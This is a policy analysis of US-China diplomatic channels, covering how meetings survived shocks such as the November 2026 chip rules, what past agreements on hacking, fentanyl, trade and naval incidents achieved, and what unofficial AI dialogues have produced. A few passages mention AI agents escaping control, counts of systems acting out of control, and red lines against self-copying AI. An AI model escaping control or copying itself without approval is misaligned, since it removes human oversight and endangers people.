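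Most likely, both governments let a low-priority meeting lapse in 2024, and the new US administration had no particular reason to revive it in 2025. No single decision ended the dialogue. This makes it harder to restore than a dialogue suspended in protest, which a summit can revive, because there is no obvious moment to resume talks that nobody values.

### Time to resumption and the share of shocks survived

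Two figures would help compare how durable different channels are. The first is the time to resumption. Ten Chinese interruptions in the table have a known end, and their median length is about 16 months. This excludes the interruption of the nuclear talks, which has no known end, and excluding such cases makes interruptions look shorter than they are. If the nuclear talks took at least 17 months to resume, which seems likely, including them raises the median to 17. The median is a better choice than the average, which cannot be calculated until the nuclear interruption has an end date.

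However, six of the ten come from Pelosi's visit and probably reflect a single decision by Xi. Using one figure for each of the six disputes, including the one over nuclear talks, lowers the median to about 12 months. A year is a reasonable rough expectation, with a range from a few months to more than two years.

The length of an interruption also depends on where the count starts. Nobody announces a lapse, so it can only be measured as the gap between meetings. The AI dialogue's gap was 28 months. The MMCA's last meeting before Pelosi's visit was in December 2021 and its next was in April 2024, also a gap of about 28 months. The AI dialogue, which nobody had cancelled, therefore stopped for about as long as the best-known contact cancelled in the Pelosi dispute.

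The second figure is the share of shocks a channel survives. A shock is an action by one government that the other publicly condemns and threatens to respond to. A channel survives if its next expected meeting takes place no more than three months late. The first table isn't enough to calculate this share, because it lists only contacts that were suspended or cancelled. The MMCA has a fuller record.

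| Shock since August 2022 | What happened to the MMCA | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cancelled its meetings | No |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Met in November 2024 | Yes |
| Tariff war, from April 2025 | Met in November 2025 | Yes |
| Arms package for Taiwan worth about $11 billion, December 2025 | Met in May 2026 | Yes |
| Chip rules, November 2026 | Met on 18 to 20 November | Yes |

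The MMCA continued through four of five shocks, or 80%. The list excludes the balloon because the channel was already closed. Adding the two earlier arms sales that stopped military exchanges, in 2008 and 2010, lowers the share to four of seven, or 57%. Adding the arms sales of the following decade, many of which did not stop military talks, would raise it again. Analysts should therefore choose the list of shocks before checking which contacts were suspended or cancelled.

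Five cases are also very few. A channel with a 50% chance of surviving each shock would still survive at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The third and fourth rows are probably more informative than the overall percentage. Announcements of arms packages for Taiwan had stopped military exchanges in 2008 and 2010, but when Washington announced one of its largest packages in December 2025, the MMCA still met on schedule.

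### The chip rules of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's chip rules of 16 November 2026 were a new test. They require companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences for the most advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented computing of this kind was on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced capacity by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

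The new US rules on AI chips were a serious provocation by Chinese standards. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The rules also strained an informal bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent, the American who leads the AI dialogue, had pushed through the restriction on remote access.

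China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, but the meetings still went ahead. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport on 18 November and held the summit on the 19th. The MMCA session in Shanghai ran from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the farm trade group met the following week. There is no result yet for the AI dialogue because its November round remains unconfirmed.

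Xi had several reasons to stay calm that were unrelated to the value of any channel. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, and he expected to see Trump again in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that he wanted stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. On 24 November China extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, though it could have retaliated quietly by letting the pause lapse. Beijing also had a reason to blame parts of the administration and deal with Trump directly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient.

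A channel's survival is weaker evidence that it is sturdy when both leaders want calm. Suppose an observer thinks a channel is equally likely to be sturdy, surviving 90% of such shocks, or fragile, surviving 50%. If it survives one, the chance that it is sturdy rises to 64%. But if both leaders want calm so much that even a fragile channel would survive 90% of the time, the chance stays at 50%. November 2026 was closer to the second case. The meetings that went ahead were also not independent tests, because one decision in Beijing probably covered all of them.

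The timing weakened the test further. Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Xi, so Chinese officials may have half expected the new rules. The MMCA delegations had less than two days between the announcement and their first session. Data centres serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, and Zhou said China's response would depend on how much its companies suffered. The meetings therefore took place before the rules had their full effect, and perhaps before China had responded to them.

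China has also tended to respond to chip rules with trade measures and to Taiwan disputes by stopping talks. Washington introduced sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and climate talks resumed the next month. It tightened the controls in October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside summit. When it tightened them again in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, but the military meetings of 2025 went ahead. The November rules were therefore not the kind of action that has usually interrupted contact. A large arms sale to Taiwan when the presidents had no summit planned would be a much harder test for the AI dialogue.

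## Earlier agreements whose effects were counted

An AI incident channel could survive every dispute over chips without preventing any incidents. Finding out whether it works requires counting what happens after the agreement, which is rare in diplomacy. People have done this for the 2015 agreement between China and the United States to stop hacking for commercial gain, China's 2018 promise to control fentanyl, a decade of trade dialogues, and the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on rules for naval encounters. These counts are useful, but they are harder to interpret than the people who quote them tend to suggest.

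### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese agency could still break into an American defence company to learn about a missile, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer copy the company's products. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, was sceptical that China would comply, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

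The best-known count is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations.

FireEye also charted how many compromises were active each month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review puts the peak at just over 70 in September 2013, while Lawfare, a website on law and national security, puts the count at 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and under 10 from autumn 2015. The peak month differs between these accounts, but all of them describe a very large fall.

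FireEye must have counted many intrusions in several monthly figures, once for each month the hackers stayed inside, because five months at 60 would add up to 300, more than the 262 compromises in the whole study. Part of the decline could therefore reflect victims removing hackers sooner rather than fewer hackers getting in. Some press reports treated the monthly figures as counts of new break-ins, which they are not.

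The timing is a bigger reason to doubt that the pledge caused the decline. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge. By Lawfare's reading, the count was already below 10 at about the time they made it, so it could not fall much further.

FireEye considered several other causes. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. The decline started within weeks or months of the indictments. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited both the indictments and the embarrassment his own firm had caused in February 2013 by exposing the officers' unit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. Mandia had an interest in crediting the exposure, and it fits the dates less well, since more than a year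 later the count was still around 70.

Xi was also reorganising the military and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have stopped soldiers from hacking companies on the side. But he placed cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force only on 31 December 2015, when the count was already low, so that step could not have started the decline. Earlier stages of his reforms may have contributed to it.

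The strongest evidence for the diplomacy comes from the summer of 2015. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Chinese hacking fell most steeply just before the summit. Obama had authorised sanctions on foreign hackers that April, and by September American newspapers were reporting that he might use them against China. FireEye suspected that Chinese officials had held hackers back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Activity was lower still eight months later, which suggests that publicity wasn't the only reason. The pledge may have helped to prolong a pause that the threat of sanctions had produced.

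Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye's finding was also somewhat credible because a company that sells protection against hackers has little to gain from announcing that the threat has shrunk.

However, FireEye could see only part of the activity, because its data came mainly from its own customers and investigations. It described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused". Between September 2015 and June 2016, it still found 13 groups inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them had entered four companies connected with semiconductor manufacturing.

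In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the hacking campaign had targeted companies that manage other firms' computer systems since about 2014. One break-in at such a company can give hackers access to many customers' networks. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. If the charges are accurate, some of the theft had moved to another agency and another method while FireEye's count was falling.

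Counting intrusions also doesn't show how many of them broke the pledge. In one case, hackers collected files about navigation software from an American technology company. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, so the theft broke the pledge only if the Chinese government meant a company to profit from it. FireEye acknowledged that it often couldn't tell whether a theft had a military or commercial purpose without knowing how the thieves used the data.

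### Fentanyl: a kept promise and rising deaths

China's fentanyl promise was much easier to check. Xi told Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018 that China would control fentanyl-related drugs as a class, and the rule took effect on 1 May 2019. Until then, Chinese chemists could evade the law by slightly altering the molecule to make a drug not yet on the list. The new rule covered the whole family, including versions that nobody had made yet. Anyone could read it and confirm that China had done what Xi promised.

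The rule also seems to have changed behaviour. American officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China fell sharply. But Mexican criminal groups took over production, and Chinese suppliers sold them many of the ingredients, called precursors, which the rule did not cover.

According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, roughly doubled in the three years after China kept its promise, from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. They changed little in 2023 and fell to about 48,000 in 2024. The rule may still have helped, because deaths might have risen even faster without it, and the pandemic disrupted treatment and left more people using drugs alone. But an evaluator who checked only whether China had passed the rule would have recorded a complete success.

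Seizures are even more ambiguous. American border officers seized about 1.3 tonnes of fentanyl in the 2019 fiscal year, about 12 tonnes in 2023 and about 10 tonnes in 2024. Seizures can rise because smugglers are sending more or officers are searching better, and fall because less is arriving or more is getting through. Weight alone is also a poor guide to the number of doses, because the purity of the powder varies.

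American overdose deaths began to fall in the second half of 2023, so renewed cooperation with China can't have started the decline. The two governments resumed counternarcotics work in January 2024, after China suspended it in 2022, and China put three more precursors under control in September 2024. Wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, probably helped reduce deaths, as did a shrinking number of people at risk, because so many had already died.

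A weaker supply of fentanyl may have contributed too. Opioid deaths also fell in Canada in 2024, which suggests a cause common to Canada and the United States. Chinese authorities could have been quietly pressing precursor sellers before formal cooperation resumed. To test this, analysts would need precursor prices and the dates of Chinese inspections and arrests, which the death figures don't include.

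China announced further controls in November 2025, covering exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico, after Trump agreed to halve his fentanyl tariff. Deaths were already falling, so a further fall in 2026 would not by itself show that these controls worked.

### What a decade of trade dialogues delivered

The United States and China held two regular economic dialogues at cabinet level in the 2000s and early 2010s. The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade dealt with particular industries and trade barriers. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which replaced a similar forum in 2009, covered broader questions. Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to find out what the meetings had achieved.

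GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014) identified 298 commitments that China made, alone or jointly with the United States, between 2004 and 2013, using the fact sheets that the US government issued after each meeting. If China made the same promise in three different years, it was counted three times, so the total measures how many written commitments the dialogues produced rather than how much China changed.

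Most of the promises set no deadline for China to act. About 17% of those from the trade commission and 18% of those from the other dialogue had one, or roughly 50 in total. Some promises would have been difficult to break. GAO's list of the commitments includes a 2007 agreement between the two governments to continue consultations "in a cooperative manner" on whether China qualified as a market economy, which any polite meeting on the subject would have fulfilled.

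GAO mainly criticized American agencies for tracking the promises they had won poorly. Officials checked progress through working groups, the US embassy and American companies in China, but no single document covered either dialogue. One Commerce Department employee kept a personal spreadsheet, which other agencies had not agreed to use. The public had to search nine trade reports. When GAO checked ten commitments to replace pirated software with legal copies, it couldn't clearly establish the status of most of them.

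Two of the nine reports conflicted. In 2013 the US Trade Representative's office reported that it could not verify whether China's provincial governments had finished switching to legal software. A month later, it stated in another report that they had. China had also promised to publish its audits of the programme, which might have settled the question. GAO had already noted in an earlier review that the office's yearly reports on China's trade compliance did not summarise how many issues it had raised or how they had ended.

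The trade office fairly objected that counting commitments can mislead, because some matter far more than others. One promise to open an industry to foreign investors could be worth more than 50 promises to hold seminars. But a count still shows how many promises nobody followed up, and some of those were important. For example, the office had not reported on China's 2010 promise that state-owned companies would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds.

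GAO also found commitments that China had kept. Industry representatives confirmed that China had removed duplicate rules on recalling medical devices, as it had promised in 2009. Chinese officials told American officials that they had acted against websites selling counterfeit medicines. American officials also credited the talks with a ruling by China's highest court that people who help others infringe copyright online share the liability. That is plausible, because the two countries had held a joint programme on that legal question in 2009 and followed it with commitments in 2010 and 2012.

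China kept a series of promises about joining an international agreement on government purchasing, with little result. Members of the agreement open public contracts to each other's companies, and a country applying to join must first list the agencies it will include. In 2010 China promised to submit a revised offer by July and did so. It then promised and submitted a second revision, and later a third. American officials complained that the offers still left out too many state-owned companies or local governments. By the time of GAO's review, China had promised yet another offer and was still not a member. Each promise had been more specific than the last, which is some progress, but the promises had not enabled American companies to sell more to Chinese agencies.

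Officials told GAO that a commitment is easier to measure when it requires a concrete legal act, such as passing a law or joining a treaty, than when it reaffirms a policy. They had linked only one commitment to a commercial result, a 2012 promise by the two governments to create conditions in which sales of legitimate goods that rely heavily on patents and copyrights would increase. Higher sales are closer to what companies wanted, but sales also depend on prices, incomes and exchange rates, so an increase would not show that China had acted.

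### Fewer collisions after the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

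The agreement set rules for captains, which Pedrozo (2012) lists in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and of any vessel launching aircraft. They also could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Officers on both sides could usually see whether the other crew had followed these rules.

Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, gives the most quoted figure, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. He took it from a 2009 article by a retired American admiral, not from a navy count. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) reports that historian David Winkler listed more than 300 reportable incidents after 1972 between the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navy. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in less than eight years. Either incidents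 became much rarer after the first two years, or the two counts used different definitions.

The starting point is also uncertain. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before any negotiations, and rose again in 1970. American complaints may have contributed to that first drop. If the figure of 100 came from an unusually bad year, some of the later fall would probably have happened anyway.

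Soviet leaders also had reasons for restraint before the agreement. Their navy was expanding around the world, and they worried that inexperienced captains might start a confrontation. They were sending more intelligence ships to watch the Americans, and these were as vulnerable to harassment as American ships. Relations with the United States were also improving. These changes made the Soviet Union willing to sign, and might have made its captains more careful even without the agreement. Redden and Saunders still consider the agreement invaluable in reducing the number and severity of confrontations.

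An incident in 1983 is better evidence of an effect than the yearly totals. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the procedure in the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets then stopped, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Relations were terrible then, so a general thaw cannot explain the change. But Foley was a participant, and a Soviet account could differ.

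In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, McKinney (2019) accepts that incidents declined dramatically but points out that Winkler used almost no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have kept their own list of American violations. Historians therefore know much more about the frequency of Soviet violations, as Americans saw them, than about the frequency of American ones.

Winkler thinks the agreement lasted because naval officers ran it. They sent complaints through naval attachés instead of foreign ministries and met once a year to review cases. The American and Russian navies were still holding these reviews in May 2021, when they met in Moscow to go through the past year's encounters, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

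The rules applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to the Crimean coast. The governments settled that dispute separately in 1989, when the Soviet Union acknowledged the right and the United States stopped asserting it so provocatively.

Pedrozo argued that a similar agreement with China would fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted free access to the seas, but China and the United States disagreed about whether American surveillance ships could operate off the Chinese coast. Much of the harassment also came from Chinese fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a deal between navies would not cover. Redden and Saunders thought that China's existing rules were adequate but that it sometimes chose to ignore them. The two militaries still adopted rules of behaviour in 2014, and the Pentagon's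 later intercept counts give some support to the sceptics.

Pedrozo's point about civilian vessels applies more strongly to AI, because private companies build and run most of the agents that have caused trouble so far.

### Whether talks replace firmer action

Critics of dialogue with China argue that Beijing keeps making the same promises while Washington postpones measures that would work better. The first Trump administration made this argument in 2018 to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, saying that China had repeatedly promised to stop pressing foreign companies to hand over technology but had kept pressing them. The purchasing agreement and the software commitments also fit this pattern. In 2004, China first agreed to extend a ban on pirated software in government offices, and GAO found 22 software commitments over the following years.

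Repetition isn't always a sign of failure, though. The software promises began with a ban on illegal copies in government offices and later covered state-owned companies, budgets for buying legal copies, and systems for tracking them. Negotiators may have returned to the subject because they had found weaknesses in earlier promises. The critics have a stronger case when a government repeats a promise without adding anything that others can check.

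The claim that talks delay firmer measures requires evidence that officials held a measure back because of the talks, and that the measure was likely to achieve more. Obama's officials had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking in 2015, and they probably held them back because Xi agreed to the pledge. Nobody knows whether sanctions would have reduced theft further or provoked China into abandoning its restraint.

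That case also suggests that governments need not choose between talking and acting. Indictments and the threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to make a deal, and the summit gave him a way to do so. The deal might not have happened without the pressure, but pressure alone might have led to retaliation instead. American officials used pressure and talks in the same months, so their effects can't be separated precisely.

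The AI talks do not appear to have stopped the US government from tightening its chip rules in November 2026. A better test of the criticism would be whether American officials delay domestic safety rules because they expect China to agree to matching ones. Such a delay would be a drawback of the dialogue even if every meeting went well.

### What made the effects countable

Three features helped people measure the effects of these agreements: a defined act that a government must do or stop doing, an observer independent of the government that made the promise, and a baseline count from before the agreement. The table compares the earlier agreements with what the two governments have promised on AI.

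| Commitment | Defined act | Observer independent of the promising government | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly; it depends on the thief's purpose | Security companies | Monthly counts from early 2013 |
| Fentanyl rule, 2019 | Yes; a published law | American border officers and medical examiners | Seizures and deaths over many years |
| Trade dialogues, 2004–2013 | Some; about one in six had a deadline | Foreign companies, for some promises | Seldom |
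| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes; specific manoeuvres | The other navy | Partial, from American records |
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Partly; no definition of control | None | None |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Opening the channel, yes; what to report, not yet | Victims of some incidents | Early public counts |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions, as Bessent described it, 2026 | No | None | None |

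The AI incident channel most resembles the earlier agreements that people could evaluate. Outsiders may be able to confirm that it opened, and companies or hospitals can report intrusions they suffer without asking either government. No one can observe whether the two pledges about human control are kept, and a clearer definition would not change that.

The fentanyl case shows that even when a promise is precise and verifiable, keeping it can give a misleading picture of success. If China and the United States each required their largest AI companies to report escaped agents, outsiders could check the laws and perhaps the reports. Dangerous activity might then shift to smaller developers or to criminals who run freely available models on their own computers. An evaluator would need to count incidents from all these sources, because incidents at the large companies could fall while total risk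 rose.

The baseline is the most urgent of the three, because nobody can collect it properly later. FireEye could show that Chinese hacking had declined before the 2015 pledge only because its records went back to 2013. Without them, the whole decline would have looked like a result of the summit. For AI, CLTR's count of systems acting out of control in July 2026 is a possible start, but one month of data cannot show a trend, and an evaluator would also need to know how many cases crossed from one country to the other.

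Better reporting would also raise the count of incidents at first, just as better searches can raise drug seizures. If an agreement led companies to disclose incidents they used to hide, the count could double while the real number stayed the same. Separating incidents that companies reported themselves from those that victims or researchers discovered would reduce this problem, since a new reporting duty would mostly affect the first group.

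## What participants and evaluators report about unofficial dialogues

Unofficial dialogues produce conversations and a few publications, which give evaluators less to count than hacking, drug seizures or near misses at sea did. Most of the evidence about these dialogues comes from organisers and participants, who know most about what happened but usually want the meetings to continue.

### Who meets, and what they publish

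The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security began in October 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) recalled that Brookings had suggested the dialogue at a Tsinghua forum that July, speaking in a public discussion among participants, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that nearly 40 people took part in the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for meetings in neutral countries, according to Brookings'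 *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, ran defence policy at the Pentagon until 2023. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels and a researcher from a think tank linked to the state security ministry. A few other "important team members" preferred to stay anonymous. If any of the anonymous members were serving officials, the dialogue would be semi-official, and its ideas would reach the Chinese government more directly.

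The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China, the United States and other countries. Signatories of their statements include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and the Canadian researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025, the latest meeting listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. They publish a statement each time. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that developers should not cross, such as building AI that can copy itself without human approval. The Venice statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, added that developers should have to prove to their own governments that their systems stay within such limits. Both proposals came from the same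 group, so the second is not evidence that the first had spread to other experts or to governments.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which relays a Financial Times report. Governments knew about the meetings. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks, and the Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part (Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*). American developers could therefore explain their safety practices, but nobody present could change the practices of a large Chinese developer.

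Other exchanges are less well documented or cover AI as one of several subjects. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on an unofficial meeting of AI experts in Thailand, about a week after the Geneva government talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day dialogue in Beijing on the digital economy, which covered chips and mobile networks as well as AI.

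| Exchange | Participants | Known rounds | Joint publications | Path into policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua | Former officials, retired officers, scholars | 14, from October 2019 to June 2026 | Parallel glossaries of AI terms | Organisers link it to the Lima pledge |
| IDAIS | Scientists and governance experts | 4, from 2023 to July 2025 | A statement from each meeting | None documented, though Bengio chairs an international safety report |
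| Geneva company meetings | American AI company staff, Chinese experts | 2, in 2023 | None known | None documented, though governments knew of the talks |
| Digital economy dialogue | Former officials, scholars, industry | 8, most recently in October 2025 | Agreed recommendations | None documented |

### How scholars evaluate such talks

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy try to trace how ideas spread beyond the meetings. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye described a process in which participants change their thinking, spread new ideas at home, and eventually influence policy. Nadim Rouhana warned in 2000 against confusing a workshop's effects on its participants with its effects on the conflict. He wanted organisers to explain how the first were supposed to lead to the second.

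Transfer is the passage of ideas from participants to officials and the public. Esra Çuhadar studied it in *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) by comparing unofficial Israeli-Palestinian work on water with similar work on Jerusalem. Her design has an advantage over a single success story because both subjects belonged to the same conflict and official negotiations. A researcher studying AI dialogues might compare two topics that Brookings and Tsinghua discussed equally often, only one of which the governments later took up.

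The transfer of ideas from unofficial dialogues to governments depends partly on who attends. As Peter Jones discusses in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), participants close to their governments can reach decision-makers more easily, but may feel less free to depart from official positions. For example, a retired colonel might be able to get a memo to a general, but spend the dialogue repeating views the general already holds.

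Participants' own reports tend to make a dialogue's effects look larger than they are. Suppose 100 people attend a dialogue over several years, and 40 of them keep coming. An evaluator surveys those 40, and 36 say they understand the other country better. The success rate is 90% among those surveyed, but if only 15 of the 60 who dropped out would say the same, it is 51% among everyone who attended. Those who stay may also exaggerate out of politeness or because funding depends on good results, and they may misremember what they believed before.

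Better evidence would come from writing that predates the meetings, and Brookings and Tsinghua have some. Chris Meserole, who helped found their dialogue, said each team wrote memos before the early rounds, including one on how AI systems fail. He thought these memos reduced the risk that either country would cut corners on its own safeguards to keep up with a rival it believed didn't understand the technology's flaws. An outside evaluator could compare the early memos with new ones by the same people, and with memos by similar experts who never attended.

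Much of the practical literature is written to advise organisers. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), for example, based the advice in *International AI safety dialogues* on research into past dialogues and their own experience. They started from the view that such events are a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, so their advice can't be used to test that view.

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua teams say they learned

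The glossary is the most concrete product. By February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25, according to Tsinghua CISS. The teams published their work in August 2024. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group, said the aim was both to agree on definitions and to find out why the two countries define things differently. She gave "meaningful human control" as one example. Two years later Tianjiao Jiang, another Chinese participant, still called for a shared definition of that term. The teams may well understand their disagreement better now, but they have not resolved it.

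Participants also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which players could not tell whether an accident involved an American or a Chinese system. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each took most seriously. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost all the players stressed the need to keep humans in control. This is good evidence of the players' views but much weaker evidence of how officers would act under orders.

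Participants have also described failures, which makes the rest of their testimony easier to believe. Xiao said the talks had met their original aim of building understanding, but that political tension had limited progress and new sanctions had made meetings harder. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in its *From Geneva* (2026) that progress was "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

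### Did the dialogue prepare the Lima pledge?

Kahl came close to claiming credit for the pledge on human control over nuclear weapons. In January 2025 he said participants had found they agreed on the principle, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and attributed the leaders' progress to the glossary. Brookings lists agreements on human control of nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. All three have a stake in the dialogue's reputation, and none cites an official who negotiated the Lima text.

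The timing allows for some influence. Schneider said her group's first scenarios already included AI and nuclear weapons, so participants had discussed the subject well before November 2024. But when CISS listed the results of nine rounds in April 2024, seven months before Lima, it did not mention an agreement on nuclear command. The teams may have reached one later or chosen not to disclose it. Meserole said they published nothing about the dialogue for its first few years so that participants could speak more freely.

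Several other routes to the pledge are better documented. In 2021 a commission created by the US Congress recommended that Washington affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons and seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The Pentagon adopted the principle in its 2022 review, which Kahl's office oversaw. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi might announce such a pledge. Paul Dean made his public request in May 2024. American participants might have brought their government's existing policy into the dialogue.

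That leaves the narrower question of whether the dialogue helped persuade China. Chinese experts might have told their leaders that the American wording was not a trap. A dated memo saying so from a Chinese participant would be strong evidence, particularly if records showed that officials had opposed the pledge until they read it. Interviews with negotiators would also help if researchers asked each side separately where the text came from. Similar wording would prove little, because "human control" is a common phrase and American officials had already used the idea in public. For now, it is plausible that the dialogue contributed to a pledge that Washington was seeking anyway.

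Such proof may never appear, because the deniability that makes unofficial talks useful also makes their influence hard to trace. R. David Edelman, a former US official and long-standing participant, said governments have "total deniability" over the results. If an official borrows an idea without naming its source, evaluators have no evidence that it came from the talks.

One account of the first official US-China round on AI casts doubt on the claim, published in China-US Focus, that unofficial dialogues had laid an important foundation for government talks. In April 2024, a few weeks before that round took place in Geneva, Hass and Kahl published suggested topics for it. Hass later called the round "shambolic" and said the governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He wasn't in government at the time, so his account is second-hand. If it is accurate, almost five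 years of unofficial discussion had not helped officials even agree on what to talk about.

Hass wanted better preparation for the next official dialogue. He and Tsinghua CISS both said Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start it, four months before the governments announced it.

### Fifteen years of semi-official nuclear talks

Dialogues on nuclear weapons have a longer record. American and Chinese experts, officers and officials met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), prepared for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, collects assessments by participants from both countries.

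The participants learned a great deal. In 2008 Chinese experts argued in front of the Americans about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They said party leaders had reviewed the policy and decided to improve China's weapons rather than build many more. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, wrote that the American team eventually stopped calling the promise insincere, though it still doubted China would keep it in extreme circumstances. The Chinese came to understand why American politicians would not say openly that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

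Governments made much less use of what the participants had learned. American officials had long assured China that US missile defences could stop only a small attack. Chinese experts explained that this capability was what worried them, because China expected to have only a few missiles left after an American first strike. Roberts found that Washington had not adapted its assurances. The United States also never made the statement about mutual vulnerability that Chinese participants kept requesting.

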